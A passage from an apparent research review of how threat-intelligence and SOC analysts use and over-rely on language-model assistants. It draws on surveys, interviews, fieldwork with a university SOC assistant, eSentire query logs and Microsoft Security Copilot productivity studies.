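The drop from 70% to 58% is too large to be chance in a random sample of 768, but the further drop to 56% may be chance. It is more surprising that a majority was comfortable with autonomous takedowns at all. However, "some autonomy" is vague, and a respondent may have pictured an agent that fills in the removal request and waits for a person to send it.

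Bromiley's survey used stricter wording and got lower numbers. It asked about confidence in AI-generated decisions "without human interaction" and let people tick as many areas as they liked:

| Decision | Share confident without human interaction |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritisation | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
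| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

Alert triage got 37% in this survey, while the routine tasks in Recorded Future's question, which included triage, got 70%. The two surveys had different respondents, but the phrase "without human interaction" probably explains much of the gap. This survey's question is also flawed because it asks "how confident" people are but offers only a box to tick, so the results don't distinguish mild confidence from complete confidence.

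In these answers, comfort doesn't simply fall as the stakes rise. As many people ticked incident response as ticked triage, even though responding to an incident can mean cutting off a server that a business depends on. Bromiley explains that people trust AI with structured tasks, such as sorting threats into known classes, and distrust it with new situations that depend on context. That explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than stakes do. It would also lead us to expect analysts to be wary of automated attribution, which depends heavily on context, but the survey didn't cover attribution.

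Recorded Future's distinction between routine and risky work is also hard to apply to threat intelligence. Its question classes report drafting as routine, which fits a summary of last week's phishing emails. But the same analyst may also ask the assistant to draft a report attributing an attack on a power plant to the Russian state, which is riskier work.

### Stated trust and reported failure

In Recorded Future's 2025 survey, 86% of respondents expressed "high trust" in AI-generated outputs, according to one page on the company's site. Another page, *Beyond the Hype*, says that 86% "trust AI-generated output". Neither page gives the question or the answer options. If respondents answered on a scale and the company counted everyone above the midpoint, the result would support "trust" but not "high trust".

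Other surveys found more doubt. Of the 18 practitioners Vasan and colleagues surveyed, 16 questioned whether AI could reliably filter raw logs, and 14 lacked confidence that it would carry out sharing tasks correctly. The options for these questions listed possible drawbacks, which makes it easy to agree with several, but 16 out of 18 is still a lot, especially since 15 of the 18 wanted AI's help with filtering logs. In Recorded Future's August 2025 survey, which wasn't about AI, half of the respondents put judging credibility and accuracy among their top three problems with their threat intelligence vendors. People who struggle to tell whether a vendor's intelligence is accurate are poorly placed to confirm that an AI summary of it is accurate.

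Surveys with different sponsors agree fairly well that lack of transparency is a leading complaint about AI. In Recorded Future's 2026 survey, 39% of respondents named a lack of auditability or explainability as a barrier, and in the SANS AI survey, 40% named transparency and trust in AI decisions as a challenge. Each was the most common answer in its survey. A vendor of AI features has no obvious reason to exaggerate this complaint, so the figure deserves more confidence than most in this area.

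In the SANS AI survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The main complaints were false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and hallucination (confident output that is wrong). SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for the survey, including Google and Microsoft, which sell such tools and had little reason to want this result.

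Wider use could explain the rise, so it doesn't show that the tools got worse. Over the same year, the share of organisations using AI for security went from 50% to 78%. If all four figures are shares of all respondents, and only users reported shortcomings, then the rate among users fell from 90% to 81%. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, similarly attributes the rise to teams now running AI at a scale where its faults become visible.

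The survey asked how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool had "provided guidance that led your team in the wrong direction". Of the respondents, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten, 13% said 11 to 20, and 9% said more than 20. About two-thirds therefore reported at least one instance, and more than a fifth reported more than ten.

It's hard to judge how serious these failures are without knowing how much each team used the tools. Twenty wrong turns a year would be a failure rate of 0.16% for a team that asks 50 questions every working day, or about 12,500 a year, but 20% for a team that asks only 100 questions a year. Heavy use also explains how high trust and frequent failure can coexist. An analyst can reasonably trust a tool that misleads the team once a month if it helps forty times a day, provided that the mistake isn't published.

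Many SOCs also have AI tools but no settled way to use them. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) had 444 responses from SOC analysts, security administrators and managers. It found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. If both figures are shares of all SOCs, 43% used the tools without a defined workflow. This matters for threat intelligence because SOC work and threat intelligence work inform each other. Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* notes that 80% of SOCs use threat intelligence in their operations.

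Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* argues that the risk lies in this gap, because analysts who use AI without validation produce polished output that nobody challenges. That is plausible, but the two percentages don't measure whether analysts check AI output. An analyst with no official workflow may check everything, and a defined workflow may be just a button that adds an AI summary to every alert.

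### What self-report can establish about reliance

People can reliably report which tools they use, roughly what they use them for, and what worries them about them. Surveys with different methods have found that summarising reports is a major use and that explainability is a complaint, so these findings are probably sound. Repeating a question each year, as SANS does, also gives a fair idea of the direction of change, even if the reported levels are inaccurate.

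Over-reliance is much harder to report, because people can't count the errors they missed. Suppose two teams each receive 50 wrong answers from an assistant in a year. The first catches 45, follows the other five and later discovers all five mistakes, so it tells SANS that the tool misled it "1–5" times. The second follows 30 wrong answers, never finds out and answers "never". The second team's over-reliance is 60%, against 10% for the first, but its survey response looks better. The 32% who reported never being misled could therefore include the most careful teams in the sample, the least careful ones, and those that hardly use AI.

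In the 2026 SANS threat intelligence survey, 49% of programmes gathered no systematic feedback on how effective their work was. In the SANS AI survey, only 25% of organisations tracked what share of real threats their AI caught, while 45% tracked the time and money it saved. An organisation that measures only savings will count faster reports as a benefit whether or not the reports are accurate.

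The same problem affects claims about oversight. SANS says that the human-in-the-loop model is "holding firm" in threat intelligence. As support, SOCRadar describes written comments in which respondents stressed that analysts must oversee high-stakes decisions. Such comments are good evidence of what people believe they should do. One respondent to the SANS AI survey described treating AI as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks, but the answer doesn't show what those checks involve when a report is late.

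A better survey would cover one recent piece of work. Analysts could open the last report they published, mark the claims that came from an assistant, and list the sources they had opened to check each one. They can remember a recent report far better than they can count mistakes over a year. Their answers would still depend on memory and honesty, and would miss errors that nobody found.

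## Interviews and fieldwork on where analysts trust model output

Interviews and fieldwork both suggest that analysts mostly let models write text and gather evidence but are much more reluctant to accept the models' judgements.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from SOCs. One exception is the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, which describes 32 interviews by Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral candidate. The interviewees included threat intelligence analysts, cybersecurity analysts and CISOs, and the interviews covered AI security tools in general. None of the studies focuses on people who attribute attacks.

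### Interviews at 17 organisations

Jonas Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees were nine security engineers, seven SOC analysts, six managers or CISOs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. None had a dedicated threat intelligence job. The researchers accepted only people who had used language models, so the study can't measure how common language-model use is.

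Participants listed possible uses for language models on a shared online whiteboard and placed each one on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow built around a model and had to argue against it. Arguing against it helped offset a bias in the task, since asking for such a workflow implies that using a model is a good idea. Finally, the interviewer presented five risks, including hallucination and over-reliance, and asked how likely and how harmful each was.

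The researchers identified 15 uses for language models from the interviews. They recorded whether each claim was based on experience or expectation, but they labelled a finding "experience-based" if even one participant had experienced it. The conference's reviewers objected that this can make an idea look better tested than it is. The table therefore separates what particular participants had done from what participants expected.

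| Task | Done in practice | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising threat intelligence | A CISO found summaries very useful for keeping up with each day's reports | Bias would hardly matter |
| Writing incident reports | One SOC went from testing to routine use during the study | High impact and easy to achieve |
| Writing search queries | A CISO found a vendor's built-in tool very helpful; others got wrong queries from general chatbots | Security-specific models would do better |
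| Sorting alerts | An analyst found models too generic; a company with over 150,000 employees automated part of its handling of suspicious logins | Records of past alerts would help |
| Detecting unusual activity in logs | No reported use | About half imagined it, with doubts about reliability and data volume |
| Analysing malware | No reported use | Models could summarise its behaviour but not untangle disguised code |

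Almost all participants said models helped summarise threat intelligence and put it in context. One CISO said nobody could process each day's intelligence by hand. Another pointed out that summarising is a language task, which is what general-purpose models were built for.

A majority of participants rejected models for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One reason was randomness. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said a red teamer. Another reason was missing context. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious without the backup schedule. Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms, because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, while a missed intruder can stay in the network.

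Some of these judgements are probably out of date. The earliest interviews took place in January 2025, and participants called untangling disguised malware an "unsolvable problem" for language models. Google's malware agent, however, now extracts hidden settings from known malware families. The backup problem should last longer, since even a much better model can't take an organisation's schedule into account unless somebody supplies it. Thurner and colleagues also expect organisational problems to outlast the limits of current models.

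The distinction participants drew between summaries and decisions is also less clear in threat intelligence than in alert handling. They most feared missing an attack, which a summary can cause by leaving something out. A summary can also change an attribution. If a summary of ESET's report on the Polish attacks omitted the caveat about initial access, an analyst who read it would believe a stronger claim than ESET made, even if every sentence in the summary were true.

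### Why people stop checking

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, and most participants blamed people rather than the software. A few admitted that they didn't always verify output themselves. Thurner and colleagues drew seven contributing factors from what participants told them:

- Lack of expertise: analysts who know less about a subject tend to trust suggestions more than senior staff do.
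- Familiarisation: constant use makes analysts less able to check the output independently.
- Normalisation: as trust grows, analysts drift into accepting output uncritically.
- Time pressure: busy analysts accept output as a shortcut.
- Burnout and fatigue: tired people have less mental energy for critical evaluation.
- Presentation bias: a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
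- Identification: people feel less personally accountable for a decision that they share with an AI system.

Familiarisation and normalisation call for different remedies. Requiring a second source for every claim could help analysts who have stopped bothering to check. It would do much less for analysts who can no longer read the underlying logs, because they would need practice without the model.

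These factors are the participants' own theories, and many concern other people's behaviour. The researchers raised the subject by defining over-reliance as a risk, and they don't report how many participants named each factor. The admissions of skipped checks are more direct evidence, but they probably understate the problem because, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they validate output.

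One SOC manager described how analysts might come to skip reviews of model output. People start to trust a model because it works well in their daily lives. They then use it at work, where it also does well, and one day they skip a review because that is easier. They keep skipping reviews until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The manager was predicting this and had not seen it happen, but it is plausible because skipping a review usually has no visible consequences. If a model gives one wrong answer in 50, an analyst who skips ten reviews has an 82% chance of missing no errors, in which case the reviews would seem like a waste of time.

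Many participants wanted models to show their reasoning and sources so they could verify the output. Others doubted that this would help. One engineer had noticed that a model can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer, and an analyst warned that citations are not always reliable. Explanations also take time to read. According to the University at Buffalo, Singh found that AI tools can reduce the number of alerts but add the new strain of interpreting complex explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails. A busy analyst may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality and not read it.

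### Help for juniors, errors for experts

Several participants thought models were most valuable for helping junior staff. One CISO's company used an assistant to train new employees, especially in its Indian office, where turnover was high. Another company built a searchable knowledge base so that junior staff could query it instead of interrupting senior colleagues. Yet some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If both views are right, the junior staff who benefit most from an assistant are also more likely to miss its mistakes.

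A model's wrong answers matter more when the analyst's later work is unlikely to expose them. If a junior analyst asks what a log field means and gets a wrong explanation, the next search may return nonsense, which would alert the analyst to the mistake. If the same analyst asks which groups use a particular technique and gets an incomplete list, nothing fails, and the omission can end up in a report.

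The senior engineer who described the knowledge base was pleased to have more time for important work. But a junior's questions show a senior colleague what the junior has misunderstood, and the company loses that information when the junior asks a machine instead.

Experienced staff can also find themselves working outside their expertise. A red teamer with more than ten years in security had to read a log from a Cisco wireless controller, a device they didn't know, so they gave the model the device's documentation before the log. This is a sensible approach because the analyst can check the answer against the documentation. An analyst who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar malware family without supplying any reports has nothing comparable to check against.

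### A company SOC

Three 2026 papers describe researchers who joined a SOC, handled its alerts and built assistants for the staff. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* and the workshop paper *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, both by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, report the same study at a company. They give the same dates, July to November 2025, and describe the same three tools with some of the same quotations. The third paper covers a university. Two senior researchers worked on all three papers, so the two sites don't provide fully independent evidence.

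Two doctoral students spent about a month remotely observing the security team at the company, a multinational, and then began handling alerts themselves. The staff wanted to spend less time gathering information from scattered systems. They also wanted help with root cause analysis, which means working out how a serious incident happened, usually against a tight deadline, and they asked for a way to find computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security software. Nobody asked for the third tool, a query builder, which the students thought of after struggling with the security vendor's query language.

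The query builder did badly at first. It relied mostly on examples from the vendor's website and couldn't read the alert under investigation, so it filled search fields with generic or invented values. Analysts asked for a separate box for pasting logs. The students also needed examples of real investigations, but busy analysts were slow to write them down until the SOC director required it. After these changes, analysts reported using the tool more often.

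The root cause tool came closest to threat intelligence work. An analyst gave it logs from an incident, and it drafted an account of what had happened, how and why, gave evidence for each contributing factor, and suggested ATT&CK techniques. The students instructed the model to state when information was missing instead of guessing. A new recruit reported regularly starting investigations with the tool to find an approach and understand what caused the alert, and thought it could help train others. Starting this way also risks anchoring analysts on the proposed cause, especially recruits with little experience to judge it against.

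According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated output as provisional. They considered whether they could quickly check it against what they already knew, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking took more time than the tool saved. The second test is limited because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The researchers don't report how many outputs analysts rejected, so it is hard to tell how strictly analysts applied these tests.

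The two papers differ about the tool for finding missing computers. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* describes a tool whose output people only had to review and accept. The other paper reports that the company had not approved automatic access to its internal systems, so using the tool remained manual. The second account is more detailed and gives a clearer idea of what analysts had.

A month after leaving, the researchers followed up with three analysts, and two said the tools were still in use. This is encouraging, but three people are far too few to estimate lasting adoption. One analyst said, "I don't use this tool everyday, but when I need it, I use it," and also said that it helped with things they didn't know. The researchers saw occasional use as a sign that analysts had not become dependent. But analysts who use a tool only for unfamiliar problems are using it when they are least likely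 to know enough to catch its mistakes.

### A university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) draws on better records of what analysts did. Two doctoral students worked in a university SOC for 14 months and built an assistant called the Companion. When an alert arrived, the Companion searched the university's logs, looked up suspicious addresses in threat intelligence services, identified the computer involved and drafted a report. It couldn't change the university's systems. It ran mainly on a 30-billion-parameter model hosted on site, which was well behind the strongest models of the time.

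Most of the SOC's analysts were students working 10 to 20 hours a week. To reduce the chance of someone missing an error, managers gave the Companion only to analysts they judged experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. The study therefore has no data on newcomers using such a tool. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them accounted for 100 of those.

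The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts kept at least part of the text on 98 tickets (91%). They agreed with the draft's verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the proposed action and recommended none, but usually kept most of the draft. The analysts relied on the Companion more readily for research and writing than for judgment. This fits what Thurner's participants said they wanted, and in query logs from another SOC, analysts also mostly asked for help understanding data.

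The published counts also show which verdicts analysts changed:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Banstola and colleagues argue that the overrides ease the worry about analysts trusting AI too much. The overrides are good evidence that analysts didn't accept everything, but analysts did accept all 38 benign verdicts, and a wrong benign verdict can lead them to miss an attack. Most alerts in a SOC are harmless, so all 38 may have been correct. The analysts may also have checked these drafts less carefully, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to find out. Even if all 38 were right, a sample this small would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8%.

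Most of the changes in the middle row seem reasonable. Fifteen of the 26 alerts that analysts changed from uncertain to benign concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. One such alert mentioned Blue Alpha, an attack group that uses these tunnels. The analysts knew that students at a university often set up these tunnels for ordinary reasons. The Companion had no tool that could supply this local knowledge.

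In those 26 cases, analysts also deleted the draft's statement of uncertainty. That is fine when an analyst has good reason to be more confident. But in a threat intelligence report, the same edit could do as much harm as dropping the confidence label from an attribution, and other organisations could not tell that the original draft was more cautious.

### How the university's analysts checked drafts

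For the first four weeks, almost nobody used the Companion. It reported its lookup results as text, but analysts were used to attaching screenshots to their reports. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, so the tool saved no time. On 28 May, the researchers added automatic screenshots of the pages behind each lookup. Analysts had run only three tickets through the Companion before then, but they ran another 105 by the end of July. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of these.

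The screenshots were useful because the model couldn't produce images, so a picture of a reputation service's page showed that the lookup had happened, though not that the Companion had drawn the right conclusion from it. In one case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's network address. The alert included, as background reading, a link to a page about malware that contacts such sites. The Companion looked up that malware and wrote its draft as if the malware had been found on the computer. A genuine screenshot of that lookup would have made the mistake more convincing. The analyst rejected the verdict and closed the ticket as benign.

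The researchers found one fabrication, a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The analyst caught it by asking the Companion where the address had come from. On most tickets (91 of 108), the analyst sent no message after the opening request. Analysts could check a draft without sending a message, by reading it and the raw tool results, but the records don't show whether they read everything or only glanced at the screenshots.

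### What changed over the months

Use of the Companion grew from near zero to 48% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks measured. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts copied more from the Companion's drafts when they had written its instructions themselves. The median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 98% on those tickets, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The researchers conclude that analysts become more comfortable trusting the output as they shape the tool.

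Formatting may explain much of this. The researchers rewrote the shared instructions to change only the layout of the draft, and median similarity under the new version was 94%. The Companion used the same method of investigation. Analysts evidently copy more when a draft already looks like the report they want to file, but this doesn't mean they are more confident that it is right.

A better test of the SOC manager's prediction about skipped reviews would be whether analysts overruled the Companion less often as the months passed. The study reports weekly figures for use but not for overrides. A decline would need careful interpretation, because the Companion also changed during the study and may have made fewer mistakes.

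The three main users thought the Companion saved them time, and the researchers estimate savings of 30% to 50%. The evidence is rough because the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took without the Companion, which the SOC didn't record. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated 15 by hand. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes but had estimated eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so that analyst may still have saved time, but the records don't show it.

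### Accountability and loss of skill

One CISO in Thurner and colleagues' study asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor. A customer whose files attackers had encrypted would want someone to answer for it and wouldn't care how advanced the technology was. Managers can also be responsible for use they don't know about. Another CISO reported that employees had forwarded data to their private email accounts to enter it into ChatGPT. Many participants nevertheless felt pressure to adopt models quickly because competitors and attackers were doing so.

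At the university, the analyst who closed a ticket was responsible for it. The Companion had no official approval, and analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues think this encouraged caution, and they ask what would happen if management endorsed the tool. Official approval could make analysts feel that part of the responsibility had moved to the organisation, an effect Thurner and colleagues call identification. Threat intelligence reports often go out under a team's name, so sharing responsibility is already normal in the field. An analyst who accepts a suggested attribution may expect a colleague to test it later, while the colleague assumes the first analyst already has.

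One of Thurner's analysts also warned about the loss of skills, comparing it to map reading, which fewer people can do now that software gives directions. The analyst predicted that the problem would get worse until SOCs could no longer function without language models.

The university study offers some early signs of dependence. When the Companion was offline for maintenance, its three main users asked when it would be back. Near the end of the study, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analyst also said that it took over boring procedural work and left more time for analysis, so this person could be getting less practice at searching logs and more at interpreting them.

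Neither fieldwork study measured skill, and Hahn and colleagues call for long-term research on how reliance on language models affects analysts' skills and judgement. One inexpensive way to begin is for a SOC to have independent reviewers recheck tickets that regular users of the assistant closed while it was offline for maintenance, then compare the error rate with the same analysts' rate from before they had the assistant. Threat intelligence teams could do something similar by having analysts investigate an old intrusion without an assistant once or twice a year.

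## What analysts ask, and what changes in live operations

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 while investigating real alerts from May 2023 to March 2024. The query log records what analysts typed during ordinary shifts, which they might forget or tidy up in an interview.

### The eSentire trial

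The analysts volunteered after an announcement on the company's internal chat. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that couldn't reach the internet or eSentire's systems, so they had to paste in whatever they wanted it to examine. Company policy barred them from pasting confidential data. That rule probably affected the results, because a single command is much easier to share without identifying a customer than a set of logs.

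Only between one and six of the 45 participants had threat intelligence duties, and the anonymised data don't show which queries were theirs. The number is uncertain because the paper's list of roles includes one "incident handler", whose job includes collecting threat intelligence and attributing attacks, and six "threat analysts", whose job is incident response. The two descriptions may have been swapped.

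Three researchers labelled each query by its phrasing, its subject and the task behind it. They first labelled the same 310 queries separately and compared results. Their agreement on the task was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then divided the remaining queries and checked each other's labels. Software grouped similar labels, and people merged the groups into themes.

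| Task | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Understanding tools and software | 163 | 5% |
| Greetings, thanks and questions about the model | 156 | 5% |
| Files and malware | 153 | 5% |
| Attacks, security and threat intelligence | 141 | 5% |
| Search queries and data processing | 120 | 4% |
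| Everything else | 392 | 13% |

When analysts asked about commands, they nearly always wanted to know what a command meant. Their text requests were mostly for better wording or grammar in incident descriptions and messages. The 5% for threat intelligence also includes general questions about attacks, most commonly how a type of attack or malware works. Singh and colleagues list threat groups among the subjects analysts raised but don't count them separately. The model had no internet access, so it would have been little help with a recent campaign.

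In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) used software to sort queries from the same trial into clusters. According to their abstract, roughly 40% of queries were about understanding complex text, such as commands. That figure seems to come from a cluster of 1,044 queries, which is 40% of the 2,588 that the software placed in clusters but only 28% of all 3,787 in their log. When they had GPT-4 sort the queries instead, 29% fell under command-line operations. Three methods thus gave between 28% and 31%, so the result doesn't depend much on who or what did the sorting, but it could still be specific to eSentire. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (May 2026), a review of the field, still classed the study by Singh and colleagues as unreplicated.

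The dates in the two papers also differ. Lochner and Keplinger describe ten months of data but date them from October 2023 to February 2024, which is only five months. At their stated average of 14 queries a day, 3,787 queries would take about nine months, so Singh and colleagues' dates are more believable.

### How use spread

Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 a day in January and February 2024. The number of analysts using the model each month rose from four in May 2023 to a peak of 25 in February 2024. By then, all 45 analysts had tried it.

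Most of the growth came from 11 people. One analyst sent about 600 queries. Of the 45 analysts, 34 were light users, though a survey would have counted all 45 as users. Leaving out the heaviest users didn't change the order of the most common tasks, so the table doesn't only reflect their habits.

Thirteen of the light users stopped using the model within two months. Nine showed no sign of frustration and may have satisfied their curiosity. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. Two other analysts ran into apparent errors and kept using the model for months. The analysts could notice all of these errors.

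### Requests for a verdict

Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Among questions about commands, the share was 3%, and all of those requests came from seven analysts.

Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decision themselves. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency whose researchers led the analysis, drew the same conclusion in its announcement, and Thurner's interviewees expressed similar preferences. But the log shows only that analysts rarely asked GPT-4 for a verdict. GPT-4 had no information about the customer's network, so its verdict on whether a command was malicious there was likely to be unreliable. Analysts might sensibly not have asked for one even if they would have welcomed a reliable one.

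Analysts also received judgements they hadn't asked for. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred the intent behind it, pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended what to do next. Singh and colleagues read the answers for context but didn't count how many included these unrequested judgements. The 4% therefore measures how often analysts requested a judgement, and they could have received one many times more often.

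Even an answer with no explicit judgement can steer the reader. One command in Lochner and Keplinger's paper starts PowerShell, bypasses its usual restrictions on running scripts, and checks whether the Windows firewall is on. A model could truthfully describe this as a routine check of the firewall's status or as bypassing a security setting to inspect the computer's defences. An analyst who reads the first description is more likely to close the alert than one who reads the second, even though both asked the same neutral question.

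*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of non-experts who used language models to detect phishing and intrusions, notes that people accept suggestions more readily when the model appears confident, whether or not it is right. Experienced analysts may be less swayed by this, but they often ask for an explanation because they don't know the answer. Explaining a system's output doesn't necessarily help either. Hahn and colleagues cite research on an explanation tool that a security team deployed. Few people used it, and it didn't make analysts more accurate.

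An analyst might paste a script into a language model and ask what it does, and the model might add that Sandworm has used similar scripts. The analyst now has a suspect in mind, but a researcher categorizing the query would label it code analysis.

### What a query log leaves out

eSentire's log contains analysts' questions and GPT-4's answers, but no record of what the analysts read elsewhere or how they resolved the alert. The researchers also had no measure of whether GPT-4's answers were correct. If two analysts asked about the same command and got the same wrong explanation, their log entries would be identical even if one closed the alert and the other checked Microsoft's documentation, spotted the mistake and kept investigating.

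Follow-up questions give few clues about whether analysts found an answer useful or trusted it too readily. In the data from Singh and colleagues, 41% of queries stood alone and the others formed 532 conversations, so about 71% of all exchanges consisted of one question and one answer. An analyst may stop after one answer because it was right, because it was useless or because they believed it too quickly. Only one query was labelled "fact checking", but this does not necessarily mean that analysts left answers unchecked. Asking GPT-4 to check itself would have been a poor way to verify an answer, and careful analysts would have gone to another source.

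Matching the log to the finished work solves part of this problem. Banstola and colleagues did this for the 108 tickets in their university study. Analysts added their own screenshots to the report on 51 tickets, which is decent evidence that they had looked beyond the draft. On 12, they filled in evidence that the Companion had failed to find.

In the same records, analysts tended to keep a draft nearly whole or replace most of it. The similarity between the draft and the filed report was at least 95% on 59 tickets and below 75% on 28. Reports on the same incident share names and addresses, so even a report written from scratch scored about 50%. Median similarity was 97% when the Companion and the analyst agreed on the verdict and 68% when they reached opposite verdicts. Disagreement seems to prompt analysts to rewrite, but an error that doesn't affect the verdict could survive in a draft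 they paste in whole.

CSIRO said in 2025 that the next phase of the eSentire research would cover two years of logs and compare them with analysts' accounts of their experience. That should help explain why analysts stopped or continued using the tool, but estimating its effect requires a comparison with people who didn't have it.

### Incident resolution times at Microsoft's customers

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't. They estimated that, in the third month, adoption was associated with a 30% reduction in the mean time to resolve a security incident.

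They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. These invented figures show how it works:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 24 hours | 15 hours | −9 hours |
| Non-adopters | 20 hours | 16 hours | −4 hours |

The non-adopters improved by four hours without the assistant, so the method assumes that the adopters would also have improved by four hours without it, to 20 hours. They reached 15, so the estimated effect is a reduction of five hours, or 25%. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method requires that they would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted the assistant.

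That assumption may not hold here, because organisations chose whether to adopt, and one that buys a new AI product may also be spending more on security in general. If the adopters in the example had hired extra staff in the same month, and the new staff saved four hours per incident, the assistant would account for only one hour of the saving. Matching organisations on known characteristics doesn't remove differences that nobody recorded. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that factors they couldn't observe prevent a firm causal conclusion.

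The statistical evidence is also thin. The researchers found no significant change in the first or second month, and the third month's result only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.0487). That result is compatible with a true reduction of almost nothing or of more than half. Three independent tests at this threshold would have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. The three months aren't fully independent, so the exact risk differs, but one narrow pass in three tests deserves caution. A delayed effect is still plausible, because analysts need time to learn a new tool.

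Even a real reduction wouldn't show that analysts relied on the assistant well, because a team that accepts every "benign" verdict without checking will close incidents very quickly. Measuring how often teams reopen incidents is a partial safeguard, since teams reopen only the incidents they realise they got wrong. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, included this measure in a second study. They estimated a 68% drop in reopenings after filtering the data, but without the filter the drop was 19% and not statistically significant.

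The second study didn't measure resolution time, so it doesn't test the 30% figure. Adopters had 23% fewer alerts per incident. Microsoft takes this as a sign that analysts stop attacks before more alerts go off. That is possible, but changes to a customer's detection rules could have the same effect. The other two outcomes, the time to classify data-loss alerts and the time to fix conflicts between device policies, have little to do with threat intelligence.

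Microsoft leaves these caveats out of its advertising. It tells buyers that organisations using Security Copilot "report" a 30% reduction in resolution time, but Microsoft's researchers estimated that figure from customer data; the organisations didn't report it. Microsoft also says the assistant reduces alerts per incident by 23%, but that figure shows only an association. Random assignment would deal with self-selection, and Microsoft has used it for narrower tasks, as in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025).

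### Usage data from 2026

Assistants have changed a lot since the eSentire trial. An analyst using Defender no longer has to paste a command into a separate chat window, because the assistant can already read the incident. In 2026, Microsoft described a shift from AI help with isolated tasks to agents that triage and investigate alerts. If analysts now ask fewer questions about commands, one reason may be that an automatic summary has already explained the commands. Analysts could therefore be asking fewer questions even as they rely more heavily on the assistant.

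Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published logs of how analysts use its threat intelligence assistant. At least some of this data exists, because Security Copilot's dashboard breaks down consumption by day, user and scenario. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) says customers had built more than 370 agents within about two months of getting the option, but that figure doesn't show how many they went on to use.

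The closest public figures come from *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), which describes a Security Copilot agent that searches for malicious activity existing alerts have missed. The agent runs at tens of thousands of organisations. It starts from an incident, builds a timeline from logs and threat intelligence, then forms hypotheses and looks for evidence for and against them. It raised a new alert in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. A typical investigation took 28 minutes and cost about $2 in model use.

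Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and marked 80% as correct, which leaves about 217 false alarms. These organisations are a small fraction of the agent's users and may not be typical. Customers also can't grade alerts that the agent failed to raise, so the 80% doesn't measure how many attacks the agent missed.

At eSentire, analysts asked for a verdict about once in every 25 queries. This agent gives one without being asked, along with a severity rating, ATT&CK techniques, suggested fixes and a written account of the attack. Customers can read that account before they grade the alert, so a high grade may partly reflect how convincing the account was.

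## Threat intelligence teams' accounts of their own workflows

Some teams have published descriptions of how they use language models. These accounts show who does what in more detail than a survey or query log can, and most concern threat intelligence rather than SOC work. But the writers chose what to include, and two of the employers, SentinelOne and Microsoft, sell security products that use AI. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a useful comparison because outsiders found errors in its reports that its published method should have prevented.

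### Extracting data from reports at SentinelOne

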